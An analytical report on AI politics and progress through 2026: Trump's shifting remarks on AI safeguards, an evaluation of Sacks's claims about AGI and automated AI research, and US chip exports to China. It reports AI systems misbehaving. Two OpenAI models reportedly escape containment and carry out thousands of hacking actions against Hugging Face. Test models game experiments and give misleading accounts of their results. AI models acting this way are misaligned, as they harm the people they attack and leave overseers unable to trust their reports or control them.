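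On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, stood near him and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. Son's claims were more definite than Trump's own remarks, which did not distinguish AGI from superintelligence.

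### A kill switch and possible controls

Trump spoke most favourably about safeguards in the spring and summer of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. In an interview that Fox Business aired on 15 April, he was open to government safeguards or a "kill switch" for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes his answer: "There should be."

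Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said Trump was "exactly right" that people need a way to turn off advanced AI so that they never lose control of it. He wanted to build the switch into AI chips, much as a phone maker lets owners disable a stolen phone remotely. Trump said much less than that in his three words. He did not say whether he had in mind a kill switch to stop an AI that had escaped its makers' control or one to stop hackers from running a stolen model.

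In June Trump told Axios that his administration had been unhappy with Anthropic "a week ago, maybe". "We didn't like what they were doing," he said, without elaborating. Asked whether he would consider using powers such as the Defense Production Act on AI, he said, "I would." The act lets a president direct private companies for national defence, and is the basis for the DX ratings that the commission on China wanted for its AGI project. His answer doesn't show whether he would use the act to restrain companies or to make them build faster.

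On 29 July, a reporter for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, asked Trump in the Oval Office about controls on AI. Hugging Face had just reported that the two OpenAI models that attacked it had carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in five days. "We're looking at controls," Trump said (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*). He added that China had "virtually no controls" and that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that they came second.

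He also said, "It's freewheeling a little bit, so we have to be careful in both ways." He may have meant "it" to refer to China, the industry or the technology. He came close to admitting that an AI had acted on its own, which made the incident so unusual, only if he meant the technology.

### The "hoax"

By September, AI companies were asking for regulation. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that AI was advancing very quickly in ways they did not fully understand, and one researcher estimated a more than 10% chance that it would destroy humanity.

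Trump responded angrily. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The same day he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (capitals his; CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as Trump's third attack on safety regulation in three days.

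He gave his reasons a week later in a Truth Social post, which Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the people who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years" from global warming were now saying that AI would kill everyone and that robots would attack. He called the AI warnings "more of a Hoax" than climate change or the investigations into his links with Russia.

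This argument is about the people giving the warning, and it is weak even as a criticism of them. The 12 years probably come from a 2018 United Nations report, which said that countries would have to cut emissions steeply by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, not that everyone would be dead by then. And the warnings that prompted Trump's outburst came from people who build AI, not from climate campaigners.

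Calling a claim a hoax also accuses the people spreading it of lying. Sacks had at least suggested a motive when he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, though a motive does not show that anyone lied. Trump did not discuss whether developers could control a more capable model, even though OpenAI had failed to contain two of its models in July.

On 22 September he repeated much of the post in his speech to the UN General Assembly, where he said of AI, "It's actually amazing, but we have to be careful." He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it and promised to encourage it, "not rein it in", according to Walker. But a day earlier he had written that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to".

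The two statements need not conflict. Trump may oppose rules that apply to every company in advance but be happy to act against a particular company afterwards. Acting afterwards works for some dangers. If a company sells software that helps criminals rob banks, prosecutors can take it to court, and other companies will be more careful. It would not help much with the danger he was dismissing, because that danger might kill everyone who could bring a case.

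On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of several AI companies. Afterwards he said they had signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports. When a reporter asked if it was binding, he said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." According to Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), another reporter asked what his intelligence officials had told him a bad actor could do with AI. He answered that "a good actor can do tremendous" things in medicine.

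### What he means by "super intelligence"

The first question that day was who should be held responsible when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. "It's not AI, it's SI," Trump replied. He had just signed the order that makes federal agencies use the new name, and he talked about the name for the next half-minute or so.

Walker found it unclear whether Trump meant the word as specialists do, and the White House did not immediately reply when Axios asked.

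The way Trump chose his new name for artificial intelligence suggests that he did not mean to announce that machines had passed a scientific threshold. He told the UN that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". Before settling on a name, he asked his followers on Truth Social to vote, and "superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls.

On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". A month later he said "AI" himself on CBS. At the end of November he claimed that the new term would be mandatory in the United States, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the September order binds only federal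 agencies, and that the courts limit how much a president can pressure companies and the press.

The new name makes some of his statements easy to misread. On 6 November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and offered to work with states that wanted more of it (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). His mention of states makes it much more likely that he was talking about the AI industry in general, though a safety researcher could take the statement as support for building machines that outthink humanity.

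In mid-October, the Russian state broadcaster RT reported that Trump had urged people not to let AI become "too super". The quote is translated from Russian, so his exact words may have been different. If the report is accurate, the remark may hint that he accepts AI could become more capable than it is now, and that at some point this would be bad. That is hard to reconcile with his calling the danger a hoax three or four weeks earlier. But he may only have been punning on his new name, as he had with "super-duper AI" in 2024.

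In 2024 Trump spoke of "super AI" as something that "they'll have" one day. By the autumn of 2026 he was using the term for what people already had on their phones. That leaves him without a word for machines far more capable than people, so if he announced that superintelligence had arrived, it would be unclear what he meant.

### China as the reason for haste

Trump's argument about China has changed less than anything else he says about AI. He told Paul in June 2024 that AI was going to happen anyway, so the United States had to take the lead over China. He also worried that China would build whatever power stations AI needed while environmental rules held Americans back. A week into his second term, he said that a cheap, capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry.

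He also says the United States is far ahead of China. At the dinner in September 2025 he said it was leading "by a great amount", and in July 2026 "by a lot". He was a little more modest when Caputo asked him about the Chinese system in June. He said that when something is hot, the Chinese are often there first, "or we beat 'em by a little bit", but added that the United States was winning in AI.

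A large lead would weaken Trump's case against regulation. Sacks estimated in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead. If safety tests delayed every American release by one month, the lead would shrink to between five and eight months, but the United States would still be ahead. Rules that slowed the training of new models would reduce the lead more, because the delay could grow with each generation. Trump did not say how much delay he would accept, or what kind of rule he would consider too burdensome.

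In July he said that whoever "wins with AI" is "going to win", and in September he wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He didn't explain in either remark what winning meant. He could have been expecting the first superintelligence to dominate the world, or he could have wanted American companies to sell the most software.

### Jobs, from speechwriters to data centres

Trump made his most specific prediction about AI and work before he returned to office. He told Paul that a technology executive in San Francisco had used AI to write him a speech in seconds. Trump found the speech beautifully written and thought that speechwriting might disappear as an industry.

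In office, Trump has promised more jobs. At the September 2025 dinner he called data centres "palaces of genius" and said that once they opened, the country would have "job numbers like our country has never seen before". The data centres themselves are unlikely to supply those jobs, because a large one can take thousands of workers to build but usually needs a few hundred at most to run. Any jobs boom after they open would have to come from the companies that use them.

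When Llamas told him in February 2026 that people feared AI would wipe out jobs, Trump said they had once feared the same of the internet and robots. He added that more people were working than at any time in the country's history. NBC's fact-checkers confirmed this, but found that 2025 had been the worst year for job creation outside a recession since 2003. A country with a growing population can set a new employment record almost every year, even when work is hard to find.

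His comparison with the internet is also hard to reconcile with his later claims that AI is "bigger than the internet" and "bigger than anything ever was". If those claims are right, the internet's effect on jobs is a poor guide to AI's.

Some of Trump's supporters had already reached that conclusion. In December 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described his support for AI as a bet on his presidency and his party. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, was warning that the technology would destroy the jobs of the working-class voters who had elected Trump.

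### After the midterms

Republicans lost more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate on 3 November 2026, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview*. Five days later CBS broadcast Ross Douthat's interview with Trump. Douthat had asked Vance 18 months earlier about a pause.

On whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, Trump said the dangers were manageable and was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that he had previously preferred to let companies police themselves, and that it was unclear how strict a safeguard he would accept.

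In the same interview, Trump said that someone at "one of the big ones", apparently a leading AI company, had been "doing something bad with AI". He said the White House had told the man to go home and kiss his wife and children good night, "because tomorrow morning, you're going to jail". Trump did not name the man or say what he had done, and Wilkins (2026), in *Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head*, doubts that the story is true. The story is better evidence of the power Trump thinks a president has over AI companies than of anything that happened.

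On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His latest remark on the subject, on 4 December, was about the name.

### Conviction, events or audience

The table lists what Trump said in 2026 about restraining AI, and what prompted it.

| Date | Occasion | Trump's position |
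|---|---|---|
| 15 April | An interview in the month of the Mythos announcement | There should be safeguards or a kill switch |
| 29 July | A reporter's question after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face | "Looking at controls", but reluctant to restrict companies |
| 14 September | AI leaders' calls for regulation | A smart president is enough |
| 22 September | His speech to the United Nations | Encourage AI, "not rein it in" |
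| 8 November | An interview five days after the midterms | Does not mind guardrails |
| 19 November | Remarks to foreign leaders | Against "any form of robust regulation" |

One explanation is that Trump has always believed AI is very powerful and always disliked restraint. His belief in its power and his argument about China are both easy to document from 2024 onwards. His dislike of restraint needs qualifying, because he was also willing to use the Defense Production Act, send in the Justice Department and, if his story is true, jail an executive. He seems to dislike rules that would bind companies, and perhaps himself, in advance, but not to mind a president stepping in when he sees fit. That position, which "SMART PRESIDENT" sums up, is compatible with nearly everything in the table.

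Events explain little of the change in Trump's tone, and the elections explain even less. Events clearly affected what reporters asked, since Mythos came before the question about a kill switch and the Hugging Face attack before the one about controls. But the September warnings made him more dismissive. Walker reports that advisers told Trump before the vote that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans. That gave him a good reason to sound cautious in September, but he mocked the warnings. After the defeat he expressed openness to guardrails, but he had declared himself "100 percent in favor" of AI two days earlier, and he rejected robust regulation 11 days later.

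He may also have been telling each audience what it wanted to hear, as when he said "I have no concerns" at a table full of technology executives. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was in the Oval Office when Trump said he was looking at controls. And in September Trump made almost the same argument to his online followers and to the General Assembly, two very different audiences.

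Trump's statements on safeguards seem to have depended more on whether someone had asked about them than on his audience. In April, July and November he spoke favorably of safeguards when an interviewer or reporter had just raised the subject. In September he raised it himself, in his posts and his UN speech, and attacked the people who wanted safeguards. The September statements are therefore somewhat better evidence of his own view, since agreeing that there should be a kill switch commits him to nothing.

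His opinion of the most extreme danger does seem to have changed. In 2024 he had heard from technology executives who were giving money to his campaign that AI might take over the human race, and he was content to wait and see. By September 2026, two months after AI models had broken out of a laboratory, he was calling such fears a hoax. By then, unlike in 2024, the warning came with a request that he regulate an industry on which he had staked much of his presidency.

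## Does close competition between models rule out a rapid takeoff?

Little of what Trump has said about AI can be tested. In August 2025, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan made claims that are easier to test, because they based their conclusions about AGI on facts about the models of the day. Sacks argued that the leading models scored about the same, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialised, and that people still had to direct and check them. Sixteen months later, there is a good deal of evidence about each of these claims.

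### What a small gap shows

A leader's advantage depends on how many months behind its rivals are and how much models improve in that time. If capability doubles every *D* months and a rival is *L* months behind, the leader is 2<sup>L/D</sup> times as capable as the rival.

The table below uses hypothetical numbers. It measures capability by the longest task a model can finish, in the hours a skilled person would need. The leader can finish a 32-hour task, and its rival is always four months behind.

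| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage | Rival's longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 22 hours |
| 4 months | 2 times | 16 hours |
| 2 months | 4 times | 8 hours |
| 1 month | 16 times | 2 hours |

Buyers would find the two products fairly similar in the top row and very different in the bottom row. A short lag is therefore compatible with both slow and very fast progress, and it matters more as progress speeds up. Early in a rapid takeoff, the companies might move down the table without the lag between them growing in months.

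The lag might not stay at four months. Companies stay close together because engineers change employers, researchers publish, and rivals can study a product as soon as it goes on sale. These forces would weaken if a leader kept its best model for its own researchers. But a leader can also get stuck on a hard problem while the others catch up.

Competition between models was already close, and progress unusually fast, when Sacks wrote his post. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years to December 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch dates the change to April 2024 and links it roughly to the rise of reasoning models, so the speedup is not evidence that AI was improving itself.

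By December 2025 Google's best model scored 154 on the index, OpenAI's 152, Anthropic's 150 and xAI's 147. Meta, which Sacks may have counted among his five strong competitors, was at 133. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a Forecasting AI Futures blog post on Anthropic's own version of these scores, puts the older trend at about 15.5 points a year. At that rate, the seven points between Google and xAI represent about five months of progress. At 28.8 points a year, one of Anthropic's estimates of the newer trend, a five-month lead would be 12 points.

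The clustering was good evidence that no company had begun to pull away from the others by August 2025. It also counts somewhat against older accounts of AI risk in which a single project gets far ahead of everyone else. But it is only weak evidence against the best-known forecast of a rapid takeoff, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. In their scenario, rivals trail the fictional leading company by only three to nine months, so they expected a close race in 2025.

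### Mowshowitz's reply, and an answer to it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered Sacks and Krishnan in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* in September 2025. He accepted that Krishnan might be right about the next six months or year, but thought government policy should depend on whether AGI might arrive within years rather than decades.

He also argued that GPT-5 was on trend, and Epoch's scores support this. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than the original GPT-4, but only about three more than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier.

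Mowshowitz's argument was weaker against the claim that all the models were about the same. He called the claim a myth and pointed out that he had changed his main model several times that year, usually to one from a different company. But Sacks meant much the same thing when he said that companies were leapfrogging each other. Mowshowitz admitted that the competition was closer than one would have expected.

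Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, had just written in the *New York Times* that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking. Mowshowitz likened such claims to dismissing a 1906 warning about a great-power war because none had broken out by 1911. When asked on X about someone who expected AGI in four to 15 years, Marcus replied that they might agree on "8-15". Mowshowitz thought this forecast was reasonable, but that a government that believed it should be preparing urgently. Krishnan had given no dates, so he may have had a similar timeline in mind. Mowshowitz also rejected the fastest forecasts, saying he would be very surprised if companies built "powerful AI" by the end of 2026, which Jack Clark of Anthropic still thought was possible.

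A reader, Thane Ruthenis, gave the strongest answer in the first comment on the post. Ruthenis accepted that AI was improving rapidly but was more confident than ever that large language models would not scale to AGI. He had tried hard to use the best models for mathematical research and coding, and had found them worse than he expected at acting independently and at "actual understanding".

Ruthenis compared the industry to Cyc, a project to create general intelligence by writing down human knowledge by hand. Its staff spent $200 million and 2,000 person-years entering 30 million assertions, hoping the system would eventually know enough to learn by itself. He thought AI companies were repeating this when they paid experts to write examples for one skill after another. If he is right, a model can improve on every benchmark without coming much closer to general intelligence, because the benchmarks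 test the skills that companies have paid to teach.

This argument supports Krishnan's conclusion better than his own did, because it does not depend on how GPT-5 was received or how close the companies are. But Ruthenis was judging o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, and much stronger models have followed. He also put about a 20% chance on language models becoming transformative or worse, and thought they might automate AI research without being AGI in his sense. He agreed that, to a large extent, policy should be the same either way. Someone could accept his whole argument and still worry about a rapid takeoff, since a takeoff requires AI that does AI research well, however it works internally.

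### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude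 was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude was assessing its own work, which is an obvious weakness. A share of tasks also doesn't measure speed. Suppose that all tasks take equally long, that people do them one after another, and that Claude finishes its 26% instantly. The other 74% still take as long as before, so the work as a whole is done only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up must come from the work that people and Claude share. Anthropic published the figure for another purpose. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it wants the public to be able to see how far AI is building its own successors.

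METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, benchmarks and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

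Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

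Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve because of better methods and because of more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
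2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model in which the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour. Researchers must therefore work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To keep up the new pace for months, the speed-up has to keep growing, so Cotra puts it at roughly ten times by now.

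That figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, but such reports are weak support. In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Researchers also disagree about how much labour must speed up to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of fivefold. Anthropic had suggested roughly 40-fold, about ten times the gain it was then observing.

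The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would comfortably count as AGI.

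They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending recent trends linearly or exponentially gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, in which automation feeds back into progress, gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's finding. It gave a later date when they also assumed that the speed-up had been just 1.2 times in May.

Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. The forecasters' record is also mixed. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that figure to 75%. In August even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now accept for November. Lifland and colleagues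 say they do not know why the model was wrong. A surprise that large is a reason both to expect AGI sooner and to trust the model's new dates less.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

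Writing code faster does not necessarily speed up research much. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter said they could test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before. Google, however, soon appeared to contradict its earlier account. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Either something changed within weeks or he was using the term more loosely than the October report did.

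The best experimental evidence against full automation comes from Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The published method makes a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the researchers' paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, program it, run the experiments and interpret the results.

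Neither model came close to matching the human method's improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, but its technique made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models then reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups were misleading about how they got it. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still didn't match the human method, so carrying out a good idea was difficult for them too.

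This was one task with one target, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better on it than models from a year earlier would have. The result is also compatible with METR's finding, because Owen and Bye tested AI working alone, whereas METR studied a company in which people choose the problems and catch the mistakes. AI could make those people ten times faster and still be unable to replace them. A rapid takeoff requires the human share of the work to keep shrinking, and in 2026 that share was shrinking quickly at Anthropic but was still far from zero.

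### How close the companies stayed

The leading companies stayed close in 2026, at least in the models they sold. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, its index score was about eight points above that of the company's previous best, released two months earlier. Forecasting AI Futures, reading the numbers off a graph, estimates that such a gain had previously taken about six months. That looked like a leader pulling away. But in November the two models at the top of Epoch's index came from different companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

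Public models are an incomplete guide to AI progress, though. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Sacks compared the products on sale in August 2025, so he could have missed a gap between the models that companies kept for themselves. Anyone who makes the same comparison now could miss a larger gap.

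When METR included every company's models, the speed-up was 1.4 times instead of 1.9. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's explanations are that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. If Anthropic really is accelerating more than its rivals, and keeps doing so, the lead that Sacks said was missing could still appear.

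Sacks's claim about specialisation is harder to judge, because models can differ in their strengths while all becoming more general. Companies do have different strengths, and Mowshowitz advised people in 2025 to choose a model according to the task. But Sacks contrasted specialisation with "one model becoming all-knowing", and companies kept building general models. Anthropic did not develop separate Claude models for code and for its research plans. Epoch's index also works only because models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others.

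Open models remained some months behind. By December 2025, no open model in Epoch AI's table had quite matched the eight-month-old o3, though the difference was within the margin of error. In July 2026, Dean Ball thought the open model Kimi K3 was competitive with the best American models.

It is hard to say whether that amounts to the 80–90% of the capability that Sacks claimed. The best open model in Epoch's table had 94% of the top score, but the scale has no natural zero, so that percentage is no more meaningful than saying 15°C is half as hot as 30°C. Capability can also be measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete. If that length doubles every seven months, a model eight months behind the leader could complete tasks only 45% as long, and if it doubles every four months, only 25% as long.

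### Directing and checking

Sacks was right in 2025 that people had to prompt models heavily and repeatedly to get useful work out of them, but this was much less true by the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos could handle work of "at least" 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's tests could measure. METR counts the hours a skilled person would need, so 16 hours means two working days of human work from a single instruction. METR was still struggling to keep up in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

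His remark that people have to verify the results has held up better. Hong and her colleagues at Epoch gave six models real tasks from their own jobs, and none met the standard they set for an employee. The misleading write-ups that Owen and Bye received are another reason to check. Without being asked, Fable 5 did extra runs that it described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

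Checking everything is no longer practical, however. In August 2026 Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions. IT之家 reports that an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 of them before they took effect. Another system flagged some 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people reviewed about 50. Sacks described a person at each end of the task and AI in the middle, but at Anthropic AI now does most of the checking as well.

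### Jobs

Sacks said predictions of apocalyptic job losses were as overhyped as AGI. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from a lack of hiring rather than layoffs.

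A loss of 700,000 is less than half of one per cent of American jobs, which is not an apocalypse. AI may not be the main cause, and the researchers call it only a possible cause. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and could not have replaced many people. Interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

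Still, the pattern is different from the one Sacks expected. He repeated the saying that people lose their jobs to someone who uses AI better, which is advice for people who already have a job. It doesn't apply to graduates whom nobody hires, and they don't show up in the layoff figures.

### The claims in December 2026

| Claim from August 2025 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The leading models score about the same | Held | True of released models; the gap between unreleased ones is unknown |
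| Companies keep overtaking one another | Held | No company has kept a long public lead |
| This refutes forecasts of a rapid takeoff | Failed | It refutes only a runaway lead that had already begun |
| Imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" (Krishnan) | Failed | GPT-5 could not disprove forecasts for 2027 or later, which are still open |
| Models are specialising instead of becoming all-knowing | Undecided | Strengths differ, but the leading models are also becoming more general |
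| People must prompt models heavily and repeatedly | Failed | Agents can do days' worth of skilled work from one instruction |
| People must verify the output | Held | Models still make errors and misleading claims, though people now check only a small share |
| Open models offer 80–90% of the capability | Undecided | They trail by months, and the percentage depends on the measure |
| Predictions of apocalyptic job losses are overhyped | Undecided | There has been no collapse, but white-collar hiring is weak and the cause is unclear |

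## Winning the race: reaching AGI first or holding the market

Trump's officials disagreed about how close AGI was, but most of them spoke of a race with China. They seldom explained what would count as winning it. Their remarks and policies suggest two answers, reaching AGI first or holding the market, which lead to opposite advice on whether to sell chips to China.

### Two ways to win

On the AGI-first view, the race ends when somebody builds AGI. The winner can run thousands of copies of it as researchers, so a lead of a few months might become permanent. The congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI reasoned in roughly this way. A country needs a great deal of computing power to train AGI and more to run the copies, so the obvious strategy is to keep the best chips away from rivals.

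On the market-share view, a country is winning as long as most of the world uses its chips and models, so the race has no set end. Michael Kratsios said in July 2025 that he wanted to "make the entire world run on our American AI stack", according to GovCIO Media. Customers also tend to stay with a supplier. Nvidia's programming tools work only with Nvidia's chips, so a company whose engineers have spent years learning those tools will be slow to switch to Huawei's chips.

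| | AGI-first view | Market-share view |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Sell none that would help train or run a frontier model | Sell older ones, so Chinese buyers stay dependent |
| Open models | A gift to rivals, who can download them and build on them | A cheap way to spread American technology |
| Allies | Partners in enforcing the controls | Customers |
| Safety | A long lead leaves time for testing, but a short one tempts people to skip it | Buyers want products they can trust, but delays lose sales |

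The two views can be applied to different countries. Kratsios divided the world into "countries of concern", such as China, and "everyone else". He wanted to sell American AI to everyone else and discourage them from passing it on to Chinese companies. Selling chips to China itself goes much further than he proposed.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be just weak enough to meet US export limits for China. The administration halted sales in April 2025 but told Nvidia three months later that they could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Between those decisions, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump in the Oval Office. Afterward, Trump said the sales would be fine as long as the government got a share of the revenue, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a *New York Times*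 article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Someone who held the AGI-first view might have accepted this, because the H20 is a poor chip for training large models. The H200 is harder to reconcile with that view. It came out in 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's best, but it does calculations roughly six times as fast as the H20.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Officials would now judge each licence application separately instead of presuming they would refuse it. Sellers had to bring foreign-made chips into the United States and pay a 25% duty before sending them on to China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License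 Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. They also had to report to the government how many of the same chips they had shipped for use in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) justified the change as necessary to maintain America's "technological superiority". Supporters of a ban could have given the same reason, so the explanation does little to show which view motivated the change.

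### The case for selling, and the reply

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the administration's hands-off approach to AI during its first year followed David Sacks's arguments. Sacks wanted the world to depend on an "American tech stack". He had told Hugh Hewitt that developers get used to one country's technology.

Huang argued for selling to China in particular, where Nvidia stood to earn billions. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Huang largely convinced Trump and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, that selling less powerful chips was good for national security. A Chinese company that buys from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei, which then has less money to develop better chips. In April 2026 Huang told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to *Nvidia halts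 H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

This argument fits Sacks's doubts about a rapid takeoff. If AI improves steadily and no one gains a decisive lead, old chips help a rival only modestly, while the rival's dependence on American suppliers may last for decades.

The critics' best reply is that selling chips to China would be reckless if AGI were near. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar argument in a January 2025 essay. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he expected it to require millions of chips. He argued that export controls might therefore determine whether China had such AI too. Amodei also has an interest in these controls, since Chinese AI companies compete with his own.

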